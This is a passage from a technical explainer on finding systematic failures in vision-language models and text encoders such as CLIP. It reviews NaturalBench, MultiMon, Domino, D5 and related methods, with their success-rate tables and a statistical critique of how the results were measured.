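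The team drew 2,600 yes-or-no items and 1,000 items with two named options from Flickr30K. Each item is one question about one photograph. They also added 4,000 items from DOCCI, a collection with long, detailed captions, and 2,400 in Chinese and Hindi, for a total of 10,000.

### Why ignoring the image doesn't work

For the two dogs, the questions and answers might look like this:

| | Photograph *i*₀ | Photograph *i*₁ |
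|---|---|---|
| Is the brown dog chasing the white dog? | Yes | No |
| Is the white dog chasing the brown dog? | No | Yes |

Group accuracy is the share of such tables in which a model gets all four answers right. Random guessing succeeds with probability (½)⁴ = 6.25%. A model that answers from the question alone, such as one that always answers "yes", gets half the individual answers right but no complete groups, because it gives the same answer across each row and is wrong for one of the photographs.

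Models can answer some questions in older benchmarks without seeing the image. For example, one benchmark asks whether there is a black giraffe in the picture, and a model can answer "no" because giraffes are rarely black. *NaturalBench* tested for this flaw by training GPT-3.5 on half the questions and answers from six such benchmarks, without any images, and testing it on the other half. GPT-3.5 scored far above chance and sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, which had trained on the same questions with the images. The same training didn't raise GPT-3.5 above chance on *NaturalBench*'s own questions.

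The team also checked whether the search for mismatches made the questions harder. When GPT-4 wrote questions for randomly paired photographs from Flickr30K, six open models had group accuracies between 69.0% and 86.0%. On the mismatched pairs, they scored between 15.2% and 29.0%. GPT-4o fell from 72.5% to 38.3%. Much of this difference must come from similarity, because two random photographs usually differ in obvious ways. A stricter comparison would use similar photographs that CLIP matches correctly. Oddly, GPT-4o did worse on the random pairs than several much smaller models, so some of those questions may have been faulty.

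Models that weren't used to find these errors also make them. On the 1,200 checked Flickr30K pairs, two such models, OpenAI's original CLIP and the largest SigLIP model tested, had Winoground-style group scores of 23.15% and 42.14%, compared with 16.67% for guessing.

### NaturalBench scores

The following results are for the 7,600 English items. The last column shows each model's single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the group accuracy it would have if its four answers were independent.

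| | Single answers | Group accuracy | Group accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.9% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The older models at the bottom get every answer right in fewer groups than they would if their errors were independent, which would be expected if they tend to give the same answer for both photographs. This gap is almost gone for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. But o3 still gets about one answer in seven wrong, which is enough to fail almost half the groups.

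For a more direct test of the tendency to repeat answers, the team adjusted how much evidence a model needed before choosing one answer over the other. The adjustment was made separately for each group, so that the model had to give each answer exactly twice. Group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6% for GPT-4o and from 14.4% to 49.7% for LLaVA-1.5 13B. Random guessing under this rule would score 1 in 6, or 16.7%. In many groups, then, a model had ranked the photographs correctly, but its bias towards "yes" or "B" was too strong for the ranking to change its answer. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the difference. Users can't apply the adjustment themselves, because it depends on knowing which photographs and questions belong together.

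The 37-point gap between o3 and humans is a 2025 figure, and newer systems may do better. More recent results also use different measures. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) reports accuracy on single yes-or-no questions from NaturalBench, which can't be compared with group accuracy. On single questions, o3 would already score 86.1%.

### Fourteen faults with little testing

Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024), in *Unveiling Glitches*, list 14 "systemic faults" in CLIP's image encoder. They used Flickr8k, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. For each photograph, they retrieved the ten most similar according to CLIP and the ten most similar according to DINOv2. Where the two lists disagreed, they gave GPT-3.5 the photographs' captions, without the images, and asked for general types of failure. GPT-4 was likewise given no images in the work on MMVP.

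They also altered photographs, for example by removing the colour, rotating the image or warping the perspective. For each photograph, they compared CLIP's ten most likely captions before and after the change. They then inspected 100 cases by hand for each type of alteration, starting from a ranking of how much the captions had changed.

The resulting list ranges from familiar problems, such as confusing colours or miscounting people, to more unusual ones, such as "hallucination of water-like features". The evidence for each is thin. Ranjan and colleagues illustrate three of the faults with unaltered photographs and eight only with altered ones. They give no example of the remaining three, which concern facial expressions, gender roles and cultural symbols. They report no failure rates, and nobody wrote new test cases from the descriptions to test whether CLIP would fail on them.

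Several of the examples also allow other explanations. After the program had warped a picture, CLIP ranked a caption about people taking photos in New York above one about women in Statue of Liberty hats. This could be a fault in recognising places, as the paper claims, or a result of the warping. Each example compares an image with captions, so either the text encoder or the image encoder could be responsible for the wrong ranking. The 14 faults are best treated as individual failures with suggested names that still need testing.

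### The work that people still do

All three projects automate the search for candidates, but they leave different tasks to people:

| Task | MMVP | NaturalBench | *Unveiling Glitches* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a real difference | People inspect the images | Annotators reject captions that fit both | The team inspects selected cases |
| Write questions | People | GPT-4 | None written |
| Check answers | Four volunteers take the test | Two annotators per question | No separate check |
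| Name the patterns | GPT-4, from people's questions | People, from a list of skills | GPT-3.5, from captions, and the team |

Paying annotators to reject bad questions costs less than paying them to write good ones. NaturalBench took about 500 hours of annotators' time at $14 an hour, or roughly $7,000. For an earlier benchmark, VQAv2, annotators looked through up to 24 similar images per question to find one with a different answer. The search for mismatches now replaces that step. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* goes further by automatically converting an existing benchmark into NaturalBench's format.

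NaturalBench did less to reduce the work of describing failures. The team defined 27 skills, such as counting, comparison and spatial orientation, and tagged every question by hand with all the skills it required. These tags can show that a model is weak at spatial orientation, but they can't reveal kinds of failure that the list doesn't cover.

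## Turning examples into a description of the pattern

In MultiMon, a language model called the categorizer reads the captions that the encoder confuses and writes its own descriptions of the patterns in them, so it doesn't need a hand-made list of skills like the one behind NaturalBench's tags. Another language model, the generator, later writes new test captions from those descriptions without seeing how the encoder behaves, so a vague or mistaken description also leads to bad tests.

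### What makes a description useful

Suppose CLIP's text encoder gives nearly the same embedding to "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat". As with the bookshelf captions, several descriptions fit this pair:

- The encoder confuses cats with dogs.
- The encoder ignores who does what to whom.
- The encoder ignores word order.
- The encoder misses small differences in meaning.

The first description, unlike the second, predicts that the encoder will also confuse "a cat on a sofa" with "a dog on a sofa". The third is broader than the second because it also covers pairs such as "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball", which describe no action. A tester could hardly find a result that counted against the fourth, because most pairs of similar captions differ slightly in meaning.

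A useful description has to yield new failing pairs, cover many failures, and exclude captions that the encoder handles correctly. These aims can conflict. For example, "ignores the word 'no' before 'clouds'" would be easy to generate new pairs from and perhaps right every time, but it would cover very few of the prompts that people type.

### From 150 pairs to a list of failures

MultiMon's prompt first presents the task as a memory test and then lists the 150 caption pairs. The printed version starts with the cat and the dog, followed by "a sky with one balloon" and "a sky with two balloons". After the list, the prompt states that an embedding model encodes these pairs very similarly although they convey different concepts, and it instructs the categorizer to give as many general types of failure as possible. Each type should be specific enough that someone could reliably produce new examples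 of it. It should also matter visually, and the categorizer has to explain how it would harm image or video generation.

Tong and colleagues sent the prompt to each language model three times and pooled the answers, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. They used pairs from MS-COCO and SNLI.

GPT-4 described the cat-and-dog kind of failure under the heading "Semantic Role Ambiguity (Bag-Of-Words)". It wrote that models might struggle when the semantic roles are flipped, which could lead to pictures with the wrong actions or interactions. A semantic role is the part that a participant plays in an action, such as the chaser or the chased. The description drops the cats, the dogs and the chasing, and keeps only the exchange of roles. It doesn't cover changes of colour or number, because these don't affect who does what. It was also detailed enough for GPT-4 to write pairs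 from it, such as "a spider catching a fly" and "a fly catching a spider".

The published descriptions may differ slightly from those the generator received. In several, including the one about roles, a comma is followed directly by a new sentence, as if someone had cut out an example. The descriptions from a separate run about self-driving cars still contain example pairs. Another team working from the published text might therefore get somewhat different new captions.

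A more basic limitation is that the categorizer receives only pairs that CLIP confuses. Many MS-COCO captions mention people, so many of the 150 pairs probably do too, but this alone doesn't mean that CLIP has trouble with people. To identify what is distinctive about the confused pairs, the categorizer would also need pairs that CLIP doesn't confuse.

The prompt also doesn't let the language model answer that there is no pattern. Tong and colleagues report that the model always produced a list. In a control experiment, they gave it random pairs of captions instead of confused ones, and it described failures in those as well, so the fact that it can name a pattern is no evidence that the pattern exists. The confused pairs clearly helped, though, because image generators made far fewer mistakes on the captions that came from the random pairs.

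### How many different failures are on the lists

GPT-4 named 14 failures of CLIP's text encoder, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. The table gives GPT-4's categories and the difference that CLIP supposedly misses in each.

| GPT-4's category | Difference that CLIP misses | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal differences | Past, present and future | Yes | No |
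| Quantifiers | Few, some and many | Yes | No |
| Swapped roles | Who does what to whom | Yes | No |
| Absence versus presence | Whether an object is there | Yes | No |
| Homonyms | Two meanings of one word | Yes | No |
| Subtle differences | Slight differences in meaning or connotation | Yes | Yes |
| Spatial relations | Where things are | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute differences | Colour, size and similar properties | No | Yes |
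| Near synonyms | Words with almost the same meaning | No | Yes |
| Numerical differences | The number of people or objects | No | Yes |
| Action and state | What someone or something is doing | Yes | No |
| Subject identity | Man or woman, adult or child, human or animal | Yes | Yes |
| Intensity | How strongly something happens | Yes | Yes |

The corpus also affected the result. Temporal differences came only from MS-COCO pairs, and numerical differences only from SNLI pairs.

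Several categories overlap. The pair "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds" fits both negation and absence versus presence. Quantifiers and numerical differences both concern how many things there are. "A child opening a birthday present" and "a child about to open a birthday present" differ both in time and in what the child is doing. Merging the categories in only the first two overlaps would reduce GPT-4's count from 14 to 12.

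"Subtle differences" is the vaguest category. Judging by the order of the published samples, GPT-4 apparently wrote the pair "a slightly cloudy day" and "a heavily overcast day" for it, but that pair would fit just as well under intensity. "Near synonyms" has a different problem, because one picture may be correct for both captions.

Merging too many categories can also hide differences between failures. For example, CLIP confused GPT-4's new pairs about quantifiers more often than its new pairs about numbers. An engineer can't tell from the wording alone whether two headings describe the same fault, because that depends on how the encoder handles new cases.

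The counts for the three language models are harder to compare than they look. Every entry from Claude and GPT-3.5 has one of GPT-4's headings, which three models writing freely would be unlikely to produce. Someone must have matched the entries to a common set of headings, and some of the matches are loose:

- Under "homonyms", Claude's description is about metaphors, idioms and abstract language.
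- Under "absence versus presence", Claude's description is about missing detail, such as an audience that only one of the two captions mentions.
- Claude's entry on quantifiers also covers singular and plural nouns, which could have earned it credit for numerical differences.
- "Subtle differences" refers to connotations in GPT-4's list, to small words and phrases in Claude's, and to similar-looking activities in GPT-3.5's.
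- GPT-3.5's entry on subject identity attributes the problem to sentence structure, but its example replaces "man" with "woman".

If the team had counted metaphor and missing detail as separate categories, Claude would still have found 11 failures. But the three models together would have found 16 instead of 14, and GPT-4's list would no longer include everything the other two found.

Headings are also unreliable for comparing encoders. When Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon on the T5 text encoder, GPT-4 listed eight failures. They describe "failure to distinguish temporal differences" as unique to T5, although CLIP's list also includes temporal differences. The descriptions under the headings show that the two failures differ, since CLIP's concerns past, present and future, while T5's concerns the time of day, such as sunrise and midnight. Another T5 heading, "inability to distinguish comparative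 and superlative degrees", is wrong as printed. The text under it is about a car following a truck and also appears word for word under spatial relationships in the self-driving list.

### Whether the language model needs the examples

GPT-4 might have produced its list from text about language models in its training data rather than from the 150 pairs. To check this, Tong and colleagues removed the pairs from the prompt and asked for failures again. GPT-4 then listed only 2 of the 14 failures, homonyms and subtle differences. They also measured the success rate of these two descriptions, which is the share of new pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

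| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Subtle differences | 53.7% | 86.6% |
| Average of the two | 29.3% | 43.9% |

The examples clearly improved the description of subtle differences. They didn't help with homonyms, where the rates correspond to about four of 82 pairs without examples and one with them. Most of the benefit came from the other 12 categories, which GPT-4 didn't name without the pairs.

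The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The list of 14 combines several replies for each of two corpora, and Tong and colleagues don't state how many times they ran the prompt without examples. GPT-4 could probably also have listed more weaknesses than it did. Its answer omitted negation, for example, although researchers had reported in 2020 that the language model BERT has trouble with it. A different prompt might have led GPT-4 to include negation.

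A repeat with a current model would probably give a different result. The MultiMon paper prints all 14 descriptions and dozens of example pairs, and many later papers discuss CLIP's trouble with negation, counting and word order. A model trained on this literature could list most of the categories from memory. The gap between 2 and 14 would then shrink, but the examples could still help find new failures.

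Such knowledge could also distort the run with examples. A categorizer with prior knowledge that CLIP ignores negation might list that failure after a single doubtful pair. To detect this, one could remove every pair involving negation from the prompt and check whether the categorizer still lists it. A stronger test would use an encoder deliberately trained to confuse things that no paper mentions, such as left-handed and right-handed guitarists, because the categorizer could identify that fault only from the pairs.

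### Grouping the errors before describing them

MultiMon leaves both the grouping and the describing to a language model. An older approach has a program sort a classifier's test images into groups first, and describes each group afterwards. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented the first such method that could describe its groups in words. It works in three steps:

1. Embed every test image with CLIP or a similar pair of encoders.
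2. Sort the images into groups that look alike and on which the classifier makes the same kind of error.
3. Compare each group's average embedding with the embeddings of thousands of prepared phrases, and return the phrase that fits best.

For the second step, the program assumes that each group has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. An image with embedding *z*, true label *y* and predicted label *ŷ* fits group *j* to the degree

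$$P(j)\,P(z\mid j)\,P(y\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y\mid j)^{\gamma}.$$

The program adjusts the groups until they account for all the images as well as possible. The number γ determines how much the labels and predictions count. If γ is 0, the program groups images by appearance alone, and a larger γ favours groups with a single type of error, such as skies in which a bird detector wrongly reports birds.

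The third step needs a correction, because the phrase closest to a group of dog photographs will usually be "dog". Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and gives phrase *t* the score

$$z_t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{group}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}).$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for "dog" and one for "snow". The phrase "dog" has the embedding (1, 0), and "snow" has (0, 1). The group's average is (0.9, 0.5), and the average for all dogs is (0.9, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "dog" scores higher than "snow", 0.9 to 0.5. Subtracting the average for all dogs from the group's average leaves (0, 0.4), so "snow" scores higher, 0.4 to 0.

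Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems, each built so that a real or simulated classifier did worse on a known subset of photographs, chest X-rays or brain recordings. Domino found the right subset in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They measured the accuracy of its descriptions only for photographs. The correct name or a synonym was the top-ranked phrase in 34.7% of cases where the subset was rare in the training data, 41.0% where the classifier had relied on a misleading correlation, and 39.0% where the training labels contained errors. The name was among the top ten phrases in about half the cases or slightly more.

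These are respectable results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but the method depends on encoders to find faults in other models. The paper's opening example is a classifier that misses collapsed lungs in X-rays *without* a chest drain. An encoder that barely distinguishes "with" from "without" could select the wrong phrase for that group, even if the program had grouped the X-rays well.

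Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, revised the method at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to speed up the checking of military image classifiers. Their two main changes were to subtract the class average from each image *before* the grouping and to replace the list of phrases with a generative vision-language model. They give GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each group, and it generates five terms for what the images share.

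The earlier subtraction matters because the main object dominates an image's embedding. Alblas and colleagues measured this on photographs of dogs with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a group's members are close together and far from other groups. Grouped by breed, the original embeddings scored 0.64, and the embeddings after the subtraction scored −0.13. The program could then group the photographs by their surroundings instead of by breed.

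It formed nine groups from 887 test photographs, with descriptions such as "snow" or "indoor, lying, closeup, furniture, dim". Alblas and colleagues checked the leading terms by hand for eight of the groups and found them correct for 79% to 100% of the images. This shows that the descriptions fit their own groups, but they might also fit images in other groups. Two of the nine descriptions begin with "indoor".

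The descriptions also reveal little about errors, because the method groups correctly classified images together with misclassified ones. The classifier's overall accuracy was 90%, and only one group was far below that, at 71%. GPT-5 mini's description of that group mentioned cluttered backgrounds, blur and low resolution. But the group has only 14 images, so 71% accuracy means four errors. With an error rate of 10%, about 4% of groups that size would have at least four errors by chance, and having nine groups makes it more likely that at least one would look unusual. The program also left 53% of the photographs ungrouped, and the published accuracies imply that these contained about half of all the errors.

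A test with planted faults was more encouraging. Alblas and colleagues damaged each photograph in one of five ways, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The program sorted the photographs into three groups that largely followed the type of damage, although it combined artificial rain with snow, and motion blur with blacked-out areas. The description of the last group mentioned blur, but also "indoor", which didn't apply consistently.

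The method did worse on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The groups mostly matched the three videos, a division the team already knew. GPT-5 mini described the worst group, on which the classifier was right only 44% of the time, as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". Those terms could apply to almost any photograph, and they omit the obviously poor quality of the footage.

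Alblas and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the subtraction assumes an image's embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for its surroundings. Averaging the embeddings of many dogs in many places removes the surroundings and leaves the dog. But if nearly every picture of one type of vehicle shows it on a snowy road, the average includes the snow, and subtracting that average removes the condition that might explain the errors.

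### Proposing descriptions and testing each one

A third approach treats the language model's descriptions as guesses. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a system that takes two collections of texts and looks for a description that fits the second better than the first. It has a proposer and a verifier:

1. A program selects texts that are typical of the difference between the collections.
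2. GPT-3, the proposer, reads five texts from each collection and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1".
3. The program repeats this with different texts until it has 60 candidate descriptions.
4. A question-answering model, the verifier, checks every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection.
5. The system returns the five candidates with the highest scores.

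In the fourth step, the verifier answers questions such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The program runs each question twice, once with the sentences in each order. For each pair, a candidate description gets 1 point if the verifier picks the sentence from the second collection both times, 0 if it picks the other sentence both times, and ½ if it picks a different sentence each time. The candidate's score is its average over the 400 pairs, so a description that doesn't separate the collections gets about 0.5.

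Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 classification datasets where people had already described the difference between two classes. They rated the best of each system's five descriptions against the human ones.

| System | Mostly the same meaning | Same or close meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no extra training, no verifier | 4 of 54 | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| With the verifier | 11 of 54 | 17 of 54 (31%) |
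| With the verifier and extra training | 22 of 54 | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| Larger GPT-3, with both | 31 of 54 | 41 of 54 (76%) |

The second row uses the same proposer as the first, so the improvement from 4 datasets to 17 comes entirely from testing the proposer's guesses. This row is the most relevant to MultiMon, which doesn't filter its descriptions this way. Tong and colleagues measured how well each description predicts new failures, but they didn't use the original pairs to reject bad descriptions.

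Tested descriptions can even improve on human ones. Researchers had used one of the 54 datasets as a test of subjective and objective language. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries. The team checked the original paper and found that the dataset's creators had collected the texts that way.

A good description also helps people find new failures. For a dataset of spam messages, the system reported that spam had more hyperlinks. The team then took ten of their own work messages that contained links and gave them to a classifier trained on this dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but when the team removed the links, it marked none of them as spam.

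Two collections usually differ in many ways, most of which don't matter to the user. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore added a stated goal to the prompt. Tong and colleagues name this system, D5, as the closest work to MultiMon's categorizing step. D5 judges a description *h* by its validity,

$$V(h)=(\text{share of A that fits }h)-(\text{share of B that fits }h),$$

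where A and B are the two collections. People rate how certain they are that each text fits, so a text can also count in part.

To measure accuracy, the team generated 300 pairs of collections with known differences. For example, A might be mostly about sports and in English, and B mostly about art and in French. If the goal is to compare topics, "is in English" is true but counts as wrong. With GPT-4 as the proposer, D5's top description was correct in 27% of cases, compared with 15% without the goal and 8% with the goal but a randomly chosen candidate instead of the one that tested best. These numbers aren't comparable with the earlier system's 76%, because that system had five attempts at each dataset and got credit for a close meaning.

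The accuracy of the tests depends on the model that runs them. In D5's published examples from real texts, the model estimated larger differences than people did. For reviews of two airlines, it put the validity of "mentions lack of legroom" at 0.38, compared with 0.16 from human raters. Over 13 such findings, the model's estimates and the raters' had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the model's scores were useful for ranking descriptions but a poor measure of their validity. Testing also doesn't remove duplicates. D5 sometimes returned two versions of one finding, such as two complaints about rude staff, much as MultiMon lists both negation and absence.

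*VisDiff*, described in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), divides the work in the same way for images. A proposer suggests differences between two sets of images, and a ranker orders them. Its benchmark includes pairs of sets with an obvious correct answer, such as origami or graffiti paired with ordinary ImageNet images, as well as paired sets at three levels of difficulty.

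### Which methods need labels

Domino and the TNO method need the correct class of every test image, both to find the classifier's errors and to calculate the class averages. D5 and VisDiff can compare any two collections, but to describe a model's failures they need one collection of its errors and one of its successes, so someone must already know which inputs the model got wrong. The D5 paper compares two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the sentences that only the first model got right and those that only the second got right. An informal tone was about 8 percentage points more common in one group. This grouping was possible only because the dataset came with correct answers.

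Erroneous agreement could supply the two collections without labels. Both would contain pairs of captions that differ in meaning according to the reference encoder, but CLIP would confuse the pairs in one collection and separate those in the other. A language model could then test each of MultiMon's descriptions on thousands of pairs from each collection. If "one caption negates the other" fit 20% of the confused pairs and 2% of the separated ones, its validity would be 0.18, and the 20% would also show how much of the problem negation accounts for. "The captions differ subtly" might fit 95% of the confused pairs and 90% of the separated ones, so its validity would be only 0.05 despite its wide coverage.

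The separated pairs in the second collection should overlap in wording about as much as the confused pairs. Two random captions usually share few words, while confused captions often share nearly all of them, so a comparison with random pairs would mainly show that CLIP confuses captions with similar wording. "A red shelf" and "a blue shelf" would be a suitable pair if CLIP distinguished them, because they differ about as little as "a few books" and "many books".

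## Testing whether a description predicts new failures

MultiMon tests its descriptions on new captions rather than captions from the corpus. If CLIP ignores quantifiers, for example, someone who knows only this should be able to write pairs of captions that CLIP confuses. The generator, which is GPT-4 unless stated otherwise, tries to write such pairs from the description, and MultiMon scores the description by how many of the pairs have similar CLIP embeddings.

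### How the success rate works

The test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the description and writes 41 pairs of captions that a model with this failure might encode similarly, even though they would correspond to different images.
2. It writes 41 more in the same conversation, because it could produce at most 41 in one reply.
3. CLIP's text encoder embeds both captions of each pair, giving embeddings *u* and *v*.
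4. A program computes the success rate:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }\cos(u,v)>0.88}{82}$$

A description that captures only a coincidence among the 150 original pairs would fit those pairs, but it should be a poor guide for writing new pairs that produce failures.

The formula doesn't measure whether the two captions differ in meaning. The reference encoder isn't used at this stage, so the only safeguard is the instruction to write captions for different images. A generator that ignored this instruction and wrote paraphrases would score close to 100%. The team later labelled 9% of pairs visually identical, which suggests that GPT-4 mostly followed the instruction. But that figure is an average, and the share may be higher in a category like near synonyms, which could easily produce pairs such as "a nice house" and "a lovely house".

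Evaluations of newer systems for testing generative vision-language models measure the validity of questions separately from the model's errors. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) reports the share of generated questions that are valid and, of those, the share that the tested model answers wrongly. In *FuzzingRL* (2026), human judges mark whether a question can be answered from the image and whether the answer is correct.

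MultiMon's pairs could be scored the same way. Suppose 12 of 82 pairs were paraphrases and all of them passed, along with 50 of the other 70. The success rate would be 62/82, or 76%, but CLIP would have confused only 50/70, or 71%, of the valid pairs. A person or a model still has to judge which pairs are valid, and a model adds errors of its own. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Google's Gemini agreed with people on 80% of 2,000 validity judgements and 75% of 1,200 failure judgements. The paper calls this reliable, but disagreement on a quarter of failure judgements is a lot when comparing similar failure rates.

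### Where the threshold of 0.88 comes from

Tong and colleagues set the threshold by labelling images that several generators had drawn from MultiMon's captions and plotting the share of failures against CLIP similarity. The share rose fairly steadily and jumped to about 65% at 0.88. A pair just above the threshold is likely, but far from certain, to produce a wrong picture, so a success rate of 100% doesn't mean that every pair will produce one.

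It's unclear whether the 65% refers to pairs or individual images. In the main text, it is the share of pairs with at least one wrong image, which would mean that 32.5% to 65% of the images were wrong. In the appendix, it is the share of individual images that were wrong, which would mean that 65% to 100% of the pairs had a mistake. The plot also uses at most 200 pairs across the whole range of similarities, so the jump at 0.88 may partly be chance.

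CLIP's training only compares images with texts, so one could also object that the similarity between two texts might mean little. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) disputes a general version of this objection. It found that the best results on retrieval and on classification from a few examples didn't require correcting the supposed distortion. However, those tasks mostly depend on broad content, so they are less direct evidence than the labelled pictures and don't establish what a similarity of 0.95 rather than 0.90 means for two captions that differ by one word.

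### Results for GPT-4's descriptions

The table shows the first seven categories on GPT-4's list, ordered by success rate. The last column gives a rough estimate of the rates at a threshold of 0.92. It assumes that the similarities in each category follow a bell curve with the published average and standard deviation. At 0.88, estimates based on the same assumption are all within six points of the actual rates.

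| Category | Average CLIP similarity | Success rate (above 0.88) | Estimated share above 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.952 | 100% | 95% |
| Quantifiers | 0.950 | 98.7% | 85% |
| Temporal differences | 0.924 | 96.2% | 55% |
| Swapped roles | 0.928 | 91.5% | 61% |
| Absence versus presence | 0.933 | 91.5% | 67% |
| Subtle differences | 0.917 | 86.6% | 46% |
| Homonyms | 0.758 | 1.2% | 1% or less |

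Success rates for negation and quantifiers stay high under the stricter threshold. The rate for temporal differences would fall from 96% to about 55%, because many of those pairs have similarities only slightly above 0.88. The average similarity is therefore worth considering alongside the success rate.

The other seven categories did worse on the whole. One reached 75%, four were between 50% and 75%, and two were below 50%. Spatial relations, subject identity and intensity averaged about 71%.

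These results don't quite match the paper's summary, in which 12 of the 14 failures produce high-similarity pairs at least half the time and 7 do so at least 75% of the time. GPT-4's descriptions reach 50% for only 11 failures. Taking the best result from GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 for each failure gives 12, but also raises the second count from 7 to 8. The summary's first count therefore seems to use the best result across models, while its second uses only GPT-4's results. The discrepancy is small, but 11 is the right number for judging GPT-4 as a categorizer.

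### How precise the rates are

A different set of 82 pairs would give a somewhat different rate. If a fraction *p* of *n* independent pairs pass, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 62.2% (51 of 82 pairs), the standard error is √(0.622 × 0.378 / 82) ≈ 0.054, or about 5 points. The true rate could plausibly be between about 52% and 73%. A category at 62% is clearly different from quantifiers at 98.7%, but not from a category at 55%.

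The formula breaks down at 100%, where it gives an error of zero. Tong and colleagues print "± 0.0%" beside some perfect scores in a separate run on driving captions. But an encoder that confused 96.4% of all such pairs would still confuse all 82 pairs in a sample of 82 about one time in twenty.

Even these margins are probably too narrow, because the pairs aren't independent. GPT-4 writes them in two long replies and tends to reuse a pattern. The published examples for absence versus presence include a landscape with and without a river, a sky with and without clouds, and a playground with and without children. If CLIP confuses one of these pairs, it will probably confuse the others, so 82 similar pairs provide less information than 82 varied ones. Generating pairs in several separate conversations and comparing their rates would better estimate the uncertainty.

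Some of the rates also can't come from exactly 82 pairs. For example, 96.2% isn't possible, because 78/82 is 95.1% and 79/82 is 96.3%. The generator probably wrote a few pairs fewer than 82 in some categories.

### What the generator contributes

A success rate depends on whether the description is true, how clearly it is worded and how well the generator follows it. To isolate the generator's effect, Tong and colleagues had Claude and GPT-3.5 write the pairs from the same seven GPT-4 descriptions.

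| Category | GPT-4 writes | Claude writes | GPT-3.5 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal differences | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Swapped roles | 91.5% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Absence versus presence | 91.5% | 90.2% | 11.4% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 100% | 80.3% |
| **Average** | **80.8%** | **86.3%** | **38.9%** |

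All three columns used the same description of the quantifier failure and the same tested encoder, but the success rate was 98.7% with GPT-4 and 0% with GPT-3.5. The quantifier pairs from GPT-3.5 had an average similarity of only 0.743, so GPT-3.5 probably changed much more than the quantifier. A pair such as "a few birds on a wire" and "many people waiting for a bus" contains different quantifiers, but an encoder is unlikely to confuse the two captions. An evaluator who had only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that CLIP handles quantifiers well.

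A low success rate is therefore weak evidence against a description. Given the same description of homonym failures, GPT-4 had a success rate of 1.2%, while Claude reached 51.1%. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may be underestimates for this reason.

High rates can mislead too, which the paper doesn't discuss. The prompt tells the generator that a model should encode the two captions similarly, so a capable generator may keep their wording close regardless of the description. It may also have learned from its training data what text encoders tend to confuse. The vague description of "subtle differences" scored at least 80% with all three generators, including GPT-3.5. The word "subtle" may simply have led them to write nearly identical captions, which would explain these scores better than the precision of the description.

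A false description would make a useful control. For instance, a tester could tell GPT-4 that the encoder confuses animal species and have it write 82 pairs like "a horse in a field" and "a cow in a field". A 75% success rate for another description would be weak evidence that it predicts failures if 70% of the control pairs also succeeded, but strong evidence if only 10% did.

The wording of the description also makes some difference. GPT-4 wrote all the pairs. For the five failures that all three categorizers named, the average success rate was 80.2% with GPT-4's descriptions, 83.3% with Claude's and 69.5% with GPT-3.5's. Each average covers about 410 pairs, so its standard error is roughly 2 points. GPT-3.5's rate is lower than chance would explain, but the difference between GPT-4 and Claude could easily be noise. Tong and colleagues attribute the differences to the quality of the descriptions,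 but descriptions under the same heading sometimes made different claims, which may account for part of the gap.

### Checking the predictions against generated images

High CLIP similarity only suggests that a picture may be wrong, so Tong and colleagues also had people look at pictures. They compared 100 pairs of captions from MultiMon with 100 from a baseline. The baseline pairs came from the control experiment, which started with random MS-COCO captions and kept every later step the same. These pairs included plausible captions such as "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall".

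For each pair, a program randomly picked one of four image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1) to draw one image per caption, giving 400 images. Two of the paper's authors labelled all of them without being told which pairs came from MultiMon. They saw one image at a time with both captions, and marked whether the image matched the first caption, the second or neither. A pair counted as a downstream failure if at least one of its images was matched to the wrong caption or to neither.

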